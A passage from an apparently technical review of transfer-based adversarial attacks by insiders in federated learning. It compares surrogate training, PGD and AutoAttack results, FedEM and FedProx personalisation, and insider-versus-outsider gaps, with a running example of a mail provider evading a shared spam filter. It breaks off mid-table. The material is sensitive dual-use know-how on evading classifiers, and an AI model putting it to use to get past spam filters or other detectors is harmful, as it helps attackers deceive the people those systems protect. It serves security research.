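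They tested this by training the surrogate in a small simulated federation. The attacker knows which client each of its pictures came from, so it can simulate those clients, train each one separately, and average the results. With few clients this raised the transfer rate only slightly, but the rate no longer fell after 20 clients and eventually reached 99%. This fits the explanation well, although it doesn't establish which feature of federated training makes the two models alike. The method also takes more computation.

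An attacker that simulates a federation must divide its pictures among simulated clients. In the main experiment, it used the same division as the real federation. Li and colleagues also tried a different random division, repeated the comparison with four random seeds, and found no significant difference in transfer rate (p = .393).

This suggests that the attacker does not need the original division, but the test was easy because the clients' pictures were a random sample to begin with. Any other random division gives simulated clients with much the same mix of classes. In the three-provider mail federation, A's customers run businesses and B's do not, so shuffling their mail together would produce clients unlike either. With only four repetitions, the test could also have missed a modest effect.

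### The headline figure of 3%

The abstract of the published paper reports a much higher attack rate than the table above. Li and colleagues achieved over 80% with 3% of the clients' data. That 3% is the data of three clients, or 1,500 pictures. Plain PGD on an ordinary surrogate reached only 57.7% with 5,000 pictures, so the higher rate depends on additional techniques.

Two of these techniques improve the surrogate. AutoAugment creates varied copies of each training picture by applying automatically chosen distortions, such as rotations and colour shifts. In pretraining, the surrogate learns from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, before it trains on the insider's pictures. With both techniques and plain PGD, the transfer rate rose from about 3% to 36% with one client and to 48% with two. It exceeded 80% with seven to ten clients. Li and colleagues summarise this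 as a success rate above 40% with one or more clients, but their own figure for one client is 36%.

They also replaced PGD with stronger attacks. AutoAttack combines several attack methods and needs no tuning. The "skip attack" exploits the shortcuts that carry signals past some of ResNet's layers by favouring the part of the gradient that flows through them. The paper's sections report these results differently.

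| Where the figure appears | Share of clients | Attack | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract of the published version | 3% | Not named | Over 80% |
| Main text | 3% | AutoAttack | Over 80% |
| Main text | 10% | AutoAttack | 85% |
| Main text | 10% | Skip attack | Over 80% |
| Introduction to the preprint | 5% | AutoAttack | 81% |
| Introduction to the preprint | 7% | AutoAttack | 85% |
| Introduction to the preprint | 5% | PGD, with augmentation | 70% |
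| Introduction to the preprint | 7% | PGD, with augmentation | 80% |

The AutoAttack figures can all be correct if the transfer rate rises only slightly, from just over 80% with three clients to 85% with ten. However, the abstract gives "over 80%" as the highest rate, while AutoAttack reaches 85% at 10% of clients. The preprint's introduction presents AutoAttack as an improvement on surrogates that already used augmentation, so the abstract's figure most likely requires both AutoAttack and augmentation, and probably pretraining as well. A client that trained an ordinary model on its own data and ran ordinary PGD would not achieve that rate.

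These aids are easy to obtain, so the headline result is a fair warning about a capable attacker. But it is weaker evidence about insiders, because an outsider can also pretrain on ImageNet. With one client, the surrogate learned from 500 of the insider's pictures and far more public ones. Some of the rise from 3% to 36% must be due to the public pictures, and an outsider with 500 labelled pictures of its own might benefit nearly as much.

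The percentage is also hard to apply to other federations. CIFAR-10 has a fixed size, so an attacker with a larger share of the data also has more pictures, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. In a federation that trains on ten million pictures, 3% would be 300,000. The attacker might need only 1,500, which is 3% of CIFAR-10's training set. Or it might need a substantial share, because a target trained on a large and varied dataset learns things that no small sample contains. Whether an attacker could control 3% of the clients in a real federation is a separate question.

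### Smaller federations and less convenient conditions

Li and colleagues repeated the attack with the same pictures divided among 10 or 30 clients. With ten clients, one malicious client achieved a transfer rate of over 60%, and two achieved 90%. With 30, three achieved over 70%, and five achieved 90%.

The attack reached 90% at roughly the same amount of data in all three federations. Two clients out of ten hold 10,000 pictures, as do 20 out of 100, and five out of 30 hold about 8,300. The number of clients seems to matter mainly because it determines how much data the attacker has. This makes small federations of large organisations more exposed to a single insider. Provider C, which holds a tenth of the mail in its federation, is much closer to the case of one malicious client in ten than to one in a hundred.

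All of these attackers used the same network design as the target. To test an attacker that does not know the design, Li and colleagues attacked ResNet50 with surrogates built on VGG16, an older design, and VGG16 with surrogates built on ResNet50. They report the same general pattern, in which data from more clients made the attack more successful. This test is narrow because both designs are standard image networks. The results on deepfake detectors suggested that an attack can still be much less successful when the surrogate's design differs from the target's.

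Clients may also take part in only some of the training. Li and colleagues simulated this by attacking the global model at different stages of its training, and again found a similar pattern. In their simulation, though, the attackers took part until the moment of the attack. A provider that left the mail federation halfway through would instead attack the finished filter, which the others had continued to train without its mail. That later training might weaken any advantage the provider's data had given it.

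The published version adds three more image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in a hundred classes), and ImageNet200 (a larger and more realistic set). The transfer rate followed similar trends on all of them. A surrogate trained centrally on all the data had a transfer rate of only 54.0% on ImageNet200, compared with 71.9% on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10 may overstate the attack's success on more realistic pictures. The comparison is not exact, because Li and colleagues stopped training the ImageNet200 target at 55% accuracy, which left it much less accurate than the CIFAR-10 target.

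### Whether having taken part matters

An insider may have an advantage over an outsider both because it has suitable data and because the target was trained on that data. The experiments described so far show that having the data helps, but an outsider could collect similar pictures and train its own surrogate. If that worked equally well, belonging to the federation would help an attacker only as a convenient source of data.

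Most earlier research on transfer doesn't answer this question because it trains the surrogate on exactly the same data as the target, as *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) points out. Under that assumption, recent methods achieve transfer rates very close to 100% on undefended models, but the attacker has the whole training set, which no insider has. The insider's case lies between this one and that of Szegedy and colleagues, whose models shared no training data.

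Li and colleagues compared surrogates trained on the malicious clients' pictures with surrogates trained on pictures from the same distribution that were not used in the federated training. They report that the surrogates trained on outside pictures worked less well, and conclude that the actual training data are crucial to a successful attack. The shared non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe could explain such an effect.

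The comparison is appropriate, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Li and colleagues show the difference as curves and do not quantify it in their discussion. Of the three outside datasets they tried, only one had an even mix of classes. The other two were deliberately uneven, and in one of them each client's pictures came from only about five of the ten classes. A surrogate trained on an uneven mix may do badly because it has seen too few examples of some classes, whether or not the target learned from the same pictures, so only the evenly mixed dataset provides a fair test of membership.

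A stricter experiment would keep the surrogate fixed and train the target twice, once with the attacker's clients and once without them. The surrogate's accuracy and training pictures would then be the same in both cases, so any difference in transfer would come from membership alone. The difference would probably be small for a single client in a hundred, whose pictures make up only 1% of the target's training data. It could be much larger for a client that supplied a fifth of the data.

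Li and colleagues also argue that an outsider could hardly imitate the overall training data of a real federation, because every client's data are different. This is plausible, but an insider would have the same difficulty. In their main experiment, each client held a small random sample of the whole dataset, so the insider's pictures resembled everyone else's. A real insider has only its own data, which may be quite different from other clients' data. Provider C, for example, may know nothing about the business mail that A's customers receive. An outsider that buys or collects mail from many places could even have a more representative sample than the insider.

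In another comparison, Li and colleagues trained the surrogate on CIFAR-100 and attacked a target trained on CIFAR-10, but the attack was ineffective. This shows that loosely related pictures are a poor substitute for pictures of the right classes. It does not show whether membership in the federation helps an attacker, because an outsider attacking a classifier of cats, ships and trucks would collect pictures of those classes.

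The evidence that having the right kind of data helps an attacker is therefore much stronger than the evidence that having taken part in training helps further. If data alone are enough, excluding untrustworthy clients would do little to protect an operator against an attacker that can get similar data elsewhere.

### Comparison with an attacker that queries the model

An attacker without the target's weights can also learn about the target by sending it inputs and recording the answers. Li and colleagues tested a simple version in which the attacker discards the correct labels from the malicious clients' pictures, asks the target to classify each picture, and trains the surrogate on the target's answers. This took 500 queries per client, so an attacker with 20 clients' pictures needed 10,000.

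The target's answers include its mistakes, which should help the surrogate learn where the target's boundaries lie. With few clients, the surrogate trained on these answers did slightly better than the one trained on correct labels. It also kept improving after 20 clients, where the ordinary surrogate began to get worse. But the surrogate trained as a simulated federation did better than it at every number of clients, without querying the target.

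In the mail federation, C could query the filter by sending 500 messages to its own account at A and checking which ones arrived in the spam folder. A might notice the unusual traffic, and Li and colleagues add that many services charge for access or watch for repeated queries. An insider with correctly labelled data can avoid most of this exposure by training its surrogate on that data. It could also use a limited number of queries to correct the surrogate, which Li and colleagues expect would raise the transfer rate further.

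The comparison does not measure what an outsider could achieve with queries, because both attackers used pictures from inside the federation and only the labels differed. An outsider would have to query with its own pictures. The experiment also covers only query attacks that train a surrogate. Other methods repeatedly adjust a single input based on the target's outputs until the target misclassifies it.

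### Later work

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of the data-only attack. The closest extension is an August 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues, which simulated federations of 10 and 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with both even and uneven mixes of classes. It used the same perturbation budget of 8/255 but 100 attack steps instead of 10. Undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the altered pictures correctly.

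That result is far more severe than what a single client achieved in the data-only experiments, but this attacker also has its own local model, which already reflects much of the other clients' training. The result therefore doesn't show that a client could do the same with a surrogate trained only on its own data.

The main data-only experiments left out the case where the attacker's mix of classes differs from the victim's. Xiong and colleagues measured this difference and found that a larger one tended to go with poorer transfer. The correlation was moderate, with coefficients above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. If the same holds for an insider with only data, a client with unusual data would need more of it than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

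Reviews of federated learning add little on this point. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) describes evasion as less widely discussed than data poisoning. The 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues has a short passage on evasion that mentions spam filters as a possible target. But its discussion of attacks by participants relies on the work of Kim and colleagues, whose insider also has a trained model.

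The known data-only experiments all use images. The searches may have missed experiments on text or language models because they did not cover those separately. C could attack a spam filter by starting from a public language model, much as the image attackers started from ImageNet, but the transfer rates for images do not reliably predict how well that would work.

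## Simulations in which the insider also holds a trained model

An insider that keeps a copy of the model from training doesn't have to train a surrogate, and the number of clients it controls matters much less. Under plain federated averaging, its copy is the target model itself, but under personalised training it is only a model related to the target.

Kim and colleagues ran the main experiments on both cases. The version published in 2023 followed a preprint, *pFedDef* (Kim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), and a workshop paper, *Grey-Box Defense for Personalized Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues). The settings and some of the results changed between versions.

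### What clients share under personalised training

For personalised training, Kim and colleagues use FedEM, a method that treats each client's data as a mixture of a few underlying kinds. The clients jointly train one network for each kind, called a component here, and each client combines the components in its own proportions:

$$h_c = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \pi_{c,m}\, h_m$$

Here $h_m$ is component $m$, $\pi_{c,m}$ is the share of client $c$'s data that belongs to kind $m$, and $M$ is the number of components, three in these experiments. Nobody knows the shares in advance. In each round, a client estimates how likely each of its examples is to belong to each kind and uses the estimates to update its shares and the components. The server then averages each component across the clients and sends the averages back.

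Suppose the three components of the spam filter correspond roughly to business mail, private mail and mail from shops, and give a message spam scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Provider A weights these scores by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a combined score of 0.73. Provider C weights them by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for a combined score of 0.33. If both providers block everything above 0.5, A blocks the message but C accepts it, so C's own filter is an unreliable test of what A will accept.

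Still, C knows a great deal about A's filter, because both providers receive the same three components from the server. C lacks only A's proportions, which are just two unknown numbers because the three add up to 1. It could look for alterations that work under many proportions. The attacker in Kim and colleagues' basic attack uses only its own combination, so the results may understate what a FedEM client could do.

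### Accuracy under attack without a defence

The published experiments simulated 40 clients. For images, the clients trained MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task combined four yes-or-no labels (smiling, male, wearing glasses, wearing a hat) into 16 classes. A third dataset, Fake News, contained news articles.

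The internal attacker ran ten steps of PGD on its own model, limiting each perturbation to a Euclidean norm of 4.5, and sent the altered inputs to other clients. An external attacker did the same with a separately trained federated model. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that the victims classified correctly. "Local" means each client trained alone.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Internal attack | External attack |
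|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Local | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Federated averaging produced the most accurate model but gave no resistance to the insider. The internal attack lowered the accuracy of locally trained models by only 5 percentage points, but those models were wrong most of the time even without it. FedEM fell between the two in both accuracy and resistance, and the insider's attack still succeeded on most pictures.

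Personalisation did not always reduce accuracy. In the preprint, FedEM classified 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and federated averaging 81%. Under internal attack, these figures fell to 10% and 0%. In the workshop paper, Kim and colleagues reported 85% for FedEM and 80% for federated averaging on CelebA, falling to 13% and 1% under attack. The effect of personalisation on accuracy therefore seems to depend on the dataset and the training settings, but FedEM was slightly more resistant to attack each time.

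The protection that local training seemed to give on CIFAR-10 nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a very similar dataset that Kim and colleagues divided among 50 clients. Internal attacks reduced accuracy from 31% to 1% for federated averaging, from 34% to 3% for FedEM and from 29% to 4% for local training. Training separate models is therefore not a dependable defence by itself.

Two features of the set-up probably make FedEM look better than it is. Kim and colleagues sorted the pictures into three underlying distributions before dividing them up, which is the structure FedEM assumes. In a real federation, clients' data may not fall into a few such groups. The preprint's analysis also concentrates on clients whose data differ strongly, and attacks between more similar clients would probably succeed more often.

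The attacker also altered pictures from its own test data. A victim with a different mix of classes might misclassify some of these pictures even unaltered, particularly if it had trained alone. Some of the errors under FedEM and local training may therefore come from unfamiliar pictures rather than the attack. This hardly matters under federated averaging, because accuracy there fell from 93% to zero.

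### Inter-boundary distance and gradient alignment

To explain why the methods differ, Kim and colleagues measured how similar the clients' models were. One measure, inter-boundary distance, is the gap between decision boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues used to explain transfer. If model $h$ changes its answer once an input $x$ has moved a distance $N_d(h,x)$ in direction $d$, the inter-boundary distance between models $h$ and $h'$ is

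$$I_d(h, h', x) = \left|\,N_d(h, x) - N_d(h', x)\,\right|$$

The "legitimate" direction points towards the nearest example of another class. The "adversarial" direction points towards an adversarial example made using the attacker's model, so it is more directly relevant to transfer.

In the mail federation, distance could be the number of changed words. If a message gets past C's filter after three changes and A's after four, the inter-boundary distance is one, and a budget of five words is enough to pass both. If it gets past A's filter only after nine changes, the distance is six and the attack fails. But the absolute value doesn't show which filter the message passes first. If it gets past A's after one change and C's after five, the distance is four, even though the message is already well past A's filter when it gets past C's.

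The preprint reports this distance for CIFAR-10 and for MovieLens, a set of film ratings that the model used to classify each user into one of five groups. The accuracies were measured under internal attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, adversarial distance | CIFAR-10, accuracy | MovieLens, adversarial distance | MovieLens, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
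| FedEM | 10.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Local | 49.7 | 38% | 10.21 | 12% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer better between models with more similar boundaries. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion well, but the MovieLens results do not. On MovieLens, the distance between boundaries was about a hundred times larger for local training than for FedEM, yet accuracy under attack was almost the same. One reason may be that the distance is an average, so a few inputs with very distant boundaries can raise it a lot. The success of an attack depends instead on how many boundaries lie within the budget.

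The other measure is gradient alignment, one of the three factors in the analysis of transfer by Demontis and colleagues. They define it as the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients:

$$R = \frac{\nabla_x \hat{\ell}^{\,\top}\, \nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat{\ell}\|_2 \; \|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

Here $\hat{\ell}$ is the loss of the attacker's model and $\ell$ is the loss of the victim's. $R$ is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For small changes under a Euclidean budget, $R$ is the rise in the victim's loss under the transferred attack, divided by the rise that an attacker with the victim's own weights could achieve.

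Suppose an input has only two values. If the attacker's gradient is (3, 4) and the victim's is (4, 3), then $R$ = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the transferred change does almost as much damage as a white-box one. If the victim's gradient is instead (4, −3), then $R$ = 0 and a small change does nothing. Under federated averaging, the gradients are identical and $R$ = 1. Kim and colleagues report alignment on a scale where lower values mean better-aligned models, so their figures are not cosines.

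An attacker that lacks the victim's weights can't calculate either measure. The measures are more useful to someone with access to all the clients' models, who could estimate which pairs of clients are most exposed to each other.

### Several clients attacking together

Malicious clients with different models can also combine their attacks. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues simulated up to three malicious clients, each holding one of the three FedEM components. Each client used its own model to compute a change to the same picture, and the attackers then averaged the changes. Averaging keeps what the changes have in common and cancels some of what works on only one model. The result also stays within the budget, since the average of several changes is never longer than the longest of them. The attack succeeded more often against undefended FedEM models as more malicious clients took part.

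Ordinary FedEM clients combine the three components, so an attacker that uses only one is artificial. But the server sends all three to every client, so one client could run the same attack without accomplices. The experiment is probably better evidence about a single client that uses all three components than about clients that collude.

Under federated averaging, extra accomplices are useless to an attacker that has the model, because they all hold the same one.

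### What the insider gains over an outsider

The gap between internal and external attacks measures what an insider gains from its position. The figures below are accuracies under attack without a defence. A positive difference means the insider did more damage.

| Training method and data | Insider | Outsider | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging, CIFAR-10, published version | 0% | 2% | 2 |
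| Federated averaging, CIFAR-10, preprint | 0% | 15% | 15 |
| Federated averaging, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 2% | 1 |
| Federated averaging, Fake News | 0% | 25% | 25 |
| FedEM, CIFAR-10, published version | 13% | 21% | 8 |
| FedEM, CIFAR-10, preprint | 10% | 23% | 13 |
| FedEM, CIFAR-100 | 3% | 2% | −1 |

In the published version, the insider gained little on undefended image models because the outsider already succeeded almost every time. The preprint shows a larger gain. In the preprint, the outsider's model was trained on CIFAR-10 data with a different distribution, and the budget was slightly smaller, at 4.0. Other settings also differed between the two versions, so it is hard to say which change reduced the gain.

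The published comparison is generous to outsiders, because it gives them a model trained by the same kind of federation. A real outsider could simulate a federation on its own computer, but it would need suitable data and would have to guess how the real one trains. The earlier experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this matters. They attacked federated CIFAR-10 models with three kinds of source model, using the same budget of 8/255 throughout. These are the shares of altered pictures that the target still classified correctly:

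| Model on which the attacker ran PGD | ResNet50 target | CNN target |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 0.05% | 3.7% |
| Another federated model | 0.15% | 19.3% |
| A centrally trained model | 24.3% | 30.6% |

With ResNet50, another federated model was almost as good as the target, which agrees with the 2-point gap published by Kim and colleagues. A centrally trained surrogate, the kind an outsider would most likely build, was much less effective. With the CNN, even another federated model was clearly worse than the target. Both surrogates were trained on the full training set, so a real outsider using its own images would probably do worse. The 2-point gap therefore understates the advantage of holding the model.

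The largest published gap between insider and outsider is on Fake News, the dataset closest to the spam filter. The model misclassified all of the insider's altered articles, but it still misclassified three quarters of the outsider's. Kim and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each article into a list of numbers, which a small network then classified. PGD on that network alters the numbers, not the words. A spammer can submit only words, and there may be no readable message that produces the altered numbers. The gap shows that having the model can matter outside images, but it doesn't show how well an insider could rewrite real text.

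An outsider can sometimes get a model closely related to the target without joining the federation. *Lorica* (Qi, Xue and colleagues, 2025) considers clients that fine-tune a public pretrained model, and treats an attacker who downloads that model as grey-box. With the largest image model tested, the clients trained 1.15 million parameters, compared with 292 million for fine-tuning the whole model. The outsider then lacks only the small part that the clients added. That part may change the model's behaviour much more than its size suggests, so having over 99% of the weights does not mean that 99% of attacks will transfer. Still, membership may become less of an advantage as more federations start from public models.

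### Attacking from a local copy under FedProx

Xiong and colleagues studied a form of training between federated averaging and full personalisation. In FedProx, each client adds a penalty to its loss for moving away from the shared model:

$$\min_{w}\; L_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|w - w^{t}\|^2$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on client $k$'s data, $w^t$ are the weights the server sent out in round $t$, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. After local training, each client has a slightly different version of the model. The attacker is a current or former client that uses its own version to build an attack on another client's version.

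The federations trained VGG11, a fairly small image network, or the larger WideResNet-28-10 for 400 rounds. Xiong and colleagues tried four gradient-based attacks. The table shows the undefended models' accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset and network | Even mix of classes | Uneven mix of classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 94.5% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 88.7% | 75.6% |
| SVHN, VGG11 | 97.8% | 95.3% |
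| SVHN, WideResNet | 96.5% | 92.5% |

Accuracy under attack fell below 1% in all eight cases, whichever of the four attacks the client used. Training on uneven data lowered the CIFAR-10 WideResNet's ordinary accuracy by 13 points and gave no visible protection. Xiong and colleagues write that the attacks tended to be slightly less effective on uneven data, but their tables can't show this for undefended models because every entry is "less than 1".

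This result is unsurprising given how FedProx works. The attacker and victim start every round from the same weights and make one to three passes over their own data, with a penalty for moving away from those weights, so their models have little opportunity to diverge. FedEM clients, by contrast, combine their components in proportions that remain different, which may be why some of Kim and colleagues' attacks failed. "Personalised" models can therefore be nearly identical or quite different, and an operator can learn little about its exposure from the word alone.

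The result is weaker evidence about former clients. Xiong and colleagues include them in the threat model but report no separate test with a model copy from an earlier round. They did find that the attack's success fell sharply as the attacker's weights grew more distant from the victim's. If provider C left the federation a year ago, the others have kept training since, and C's old filter may now be a much poorer guide to theirs.

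They also state that the attack works regardless of the structure of the victim's model. The experiments can't support this because FedProx averages the clients' weights, which requires every client's model to have the same structure.

*Towards Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (Fan and Chen, 2026) similarly reports that other common personalised methods are more vulnerable to transferred attacks than centralised training is.

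### Why the results do not share a scale

These figures are not comparable with the transfer rates of insiders that have only data, because the experiments differ in too many ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Kim and colleagues, published version | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's starting point | Its clients' pictures | Its own trained model | Its own trained model |
| Target | The global model | Another client's model | Another client's model |
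| Image networks | ResNet50, small CNN | MobileNetV2 | VGG11, WideResNet |
| Budget on CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value | Euclidean length of 4.5 | 8/255, norm not named |
| Attack steps | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Main measure | Transfer rate | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack |

Accuracy under attack includes pictures that a model misclassified before they were altered, while the transfer rate excludes them. A victim that classifies 38% of unaltered pictures correctly can therefore score no more than about 38% under attack.

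The budgets are hard to compare because Kim and colleagues do not state the scale of their pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 4.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by about 21 of its 255 steps, compared with 8 in the other two studies. It would also allow an attacker to turn 20 values from fully off to fully on and leave the rest alone, which a limit on each value forbids. But many researchers also divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10. In that case, the same length spread evenly shifts each value by only about 5 steps, which is less than the 8 in the other studies.

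The pixel values in the preprint may have been rescaled. With values between 0 and 1, no two CIFAR-10 pictures can be more than 55.4 apart, yet the average adversarial inter-boundary distance between locally trained models was 49.7, close to that maximum. Either the values covered a wider range, or the search for the boundaries went far outside the space of possible pictures.

It is safest to compare results within one study. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, one client out of 100 trained an ordinary surrogate on its own pictures and achieved a transfer rate of 2.5% against ResNet50. An attacker with the same budget and the weights of the same kind of model reduced that model's accuracy to 0.05%. These are different measures, but that could not explain such a wide gap. In a large federation that trains one model for everybody, whether a client can read the weights matters far more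 than how much data it has.

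## Experiments on whether federated training itself makes the attack harder

Li and colleagues also argue that a federated model resists adversarial examples better than a centrally trained model of equal accuracy, because federated training spreads the data over many clients and averages their updates. If they are right, training the filter together gives the mail providers some protection against provider C.

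### White-box attacks at equal accuracy

Central training usually produces a more accurate model than federated training, so Li and colleagues compared the two by stopping training when both models reached the same accuracy on unaltered images. They then attacked each model using PGD with full access to its weights. They also tested fully trained models and models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

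| Network | Central, stopped early | Federated, stopped early | Central, full training | Federated, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.01% (90.2%) | 0.05% (90.3%) | 0.40% (95.2%) | 0.02% (92.3%) |
| CNN | 1.24% (75.1%) | 3.68% (75.1%) | 0.35% (82.4%) | 3.98% (76.8%) |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 23.27% (81.2%) | 36.44% (80.1%) | 46.09% (89.5%) | 39.11% (81.1%) |

For the ordinary ResNet50 at equal accuracy, the federated model classified 5 of the 10,000 altered test pictures correctly and the central model 1, which is no real difference. The federated CNN classified 368 correctly, compared with 124 for the central one. The gap was widest on ImageNet200, where the federated model classified 13.42% of the altered pictures correctly and the central model 3.68%, with both trained to 55% accuracy.

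The adversarially trained models show how stopping training early to match accuracy can distort the comparison. When the two models were equally accurate on unaltered pictures, the federated model's accuracy under attack was 13 percentage points higher, but after full training the central model's was 7 points higher. At the matched point, the central model was still 8 points below its final accuracy on unaltered pictures, and its accuracy under attack doubled in the remaining training. The federated model had only one point left to gain on unaltered pictures. The matched comparison was therefore between a partly trained central model and an almost fully trained federated one, whereas an operator would choose between fully trained models.

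Li and colleagues write that, after full training, the federated models were less accurate than the central ones both with and without an attack. Their results for the CNN contradict this, since under attack the federated model's accuracy was 3.98% and the central model's was 0.35%.

Small differences like these may also depend on the attack, which took only ten steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, used 40 steps and almost the same budget on CIFAR-10. The central model classified 94.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and the federated model 85.8%, and the attack reduced both accuracies to zero. The accuracy of a federated model trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, also fell to zero. The central and federated models were not matched for accuracy, but the results give no sign that federated training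 protects a model whose weights the attacker has.

Evidence from adversarially trained models supports the same conclusion. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) compared central training with federated training on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data. Under two white-box attacks, the federated results came within 5% and 7% of the central ones, so federated training was roughly as effective as central training but not better. The paper also reports 99.26% accuracy on unaltered test images for an ordinary ResNet-18, well above what that network usually reaches, so its figures call for some caution.

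### Transfer between central and federated models

An insider who has only data can't run a white-box attack, so transfer matters more for this threat. Li and colleagues trained surrogates and targets both ways, stopped them at equal accuracy, and tested every combination. These are the transfer rates.

| Surrogate | Target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
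| Central | Central | 91.48% | 68.19% | 83.13% |
| Central | Federated | 71.94% | 56.59% | 54.00% |
| Federated | Central | 97.67% | 71.84% | 86.74% |
| Federated | Federated | 99.83% | 76.32% | 95.60% |

Attacks built with a centrally trained surrogate succeeded much less often against the federated target than against the central one, by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet50. But with a federated surrogate, the federated target was easier to fool in all three columns. If federated training itself made the model robust, the model should resist attacks from both surrogates. More likely, a centrally trained surrogate resembles a federated target less closely than it resembles another central model.

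Averaging the two rows for each kind of target and comparing the averages gives the effect of the target alone, and the same method works for the surrogate. Comparing the two matched pairs with the two mismatched pairs gives the effect of training both models in the same way.

| Change | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | CNN, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated instead of central surrogate | +17.0 points | +11.7 | +22.6 |
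| Surrogate and target trained the same way | +10.9 | +8.0 | +19.0 |
| Central instead of federated target | +8.7 | +3.6 | +10.1 |

The choice of target matters least each time. The federated models may still be somewhat more robust, but the evidence is weak. The CNN's 3.6-point difference is little more than the 3-point difference between two apparently identical attacks by Li and colleagues, so it could easily be variation between training runs.

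In all three columns, a federated surrogate fooled the central target more often than a central surrogate did. This is the largest effect, and Li and colleagues partly overlook it. They write that examples transfer better between models trained in the same way than between models trained differently, which is true on average. But federated models seem to be unusually good surrogates, which helps an attacker that can simulate a federation.

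Another of their experiments fits the mismatch explanation, though its figures are puzzling. They attacked with copies of the federated model saved after 20, 40 and 60 epochs of a run that stopped at about 75. The transfer rates were 90.0%, 91.5% and 94.7%, far above the 68.9% for a central surrogate trained on all the data, so even an early copy from the same run was a better surrogate than a separately trained central model. However, they report a rate of only 91.48% for the white-box attack, which should be close to 100% because the model's accuracy under attack was 0.05%. The 91.48% is identical to the central-to-central rate, which suggests a mix-up in the table or a different target.

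Xiong and colleagues later compared central and federated models, all adversarially trained. Under four transferred attacks on CIFAR-10, the central VGG11 classified 93% to 95% of altered pictures correctly, and the standard federated version 78% to 84%. On SVHN the ranges were 85% to 93% and 43% to 54%. The difference was small only for WideResNet on CIFAR-10. They do not describe the surrogate they used against the central models, so a mismatch between the surrogate and those models could have favoured them. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a general advantage for federated training.

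### Differences in training other than federation

Li and colleagues also trained their central and federated models with different settings. The central models used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01 and a momentum (the fraction of each step carried over into the next) of 0.9. The federated clients used a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum. Some of the mismatch may come from these settings rather than from splitting up the data.

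Andreina and colleagues found signs that such settings matter. They studied groups of separately trained models that classify a picture by averaging their predictions rather than their weights. On CIFAR-10, groups whose models each had their own tuned learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) were 34.5 percentage points more robust to transferred attacks than ordinary groups. Varying the network design or the optimiser had no significant effect.

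The 34.5-point estimate probably overstates the effect of the settings, because the groups also differed in their training data. Each member of a tuned group trained on its own part of the dataset, while every member of an ordinary group trained on all of it. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, the same estimate was 0.3 points and not statistically significant (p = .471).

Stopping early can also change how well a surrogate works. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 after epochs 50 and 100. Adversarial examples transferred best from the models saved at epochs 51 to 55, and transferred less well from later ones. This peak did not appear when the learning rate stayed constant. Two surrogates stopped at 90% accuracy may therefore be at very different stages of this rise and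 fall in transferability, especially if one is federated and the other is not.

Gubri and colleagues connect the peak with flatness. A model lies in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely change its loss. Surrogates trained to seek flat regions transferred up to 28.8 points better than surrogates whose training was stopped early. Averaging weights from late in training is one known way to reach a flat region. Federated averaging also averages weights, so flatness might explain why federated surrogates work so well, but Li and colleagues did not measure flatness.

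### Varying the clients and their data

Li and colleagues tested which part of federated training makes the attack harder by changing one property of the federation at a time. They divided the same pictures among more clients, made some clients' datasets larger than others', or gave clients different mixes of classes. After each change, they trained new target models and attacked them with a centrally trained surrogate.

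The experiments controlled the mix of classes each client held, either by capping the number of classes per client or by dividing the pictures randomly according to a Dirichlet distribution with concentration α. When α is low, most of a client's pictures come from a few classes, and as α rises, the clients' mixes become more alike. In the mail federation, a low α would mean that one provider receives almost nothing but spam while another receives almost no spam.

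The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each property and the transfer rate. A coefficient of 1 means the transfer rate always rises as the property increases, −1 means it always falls, and 0 means there is no consistent direction. The last two rows concern the number of clients whose updates the server averages in each round.

| Property that increases | ResNet50 | CNN |
|---|---|---|
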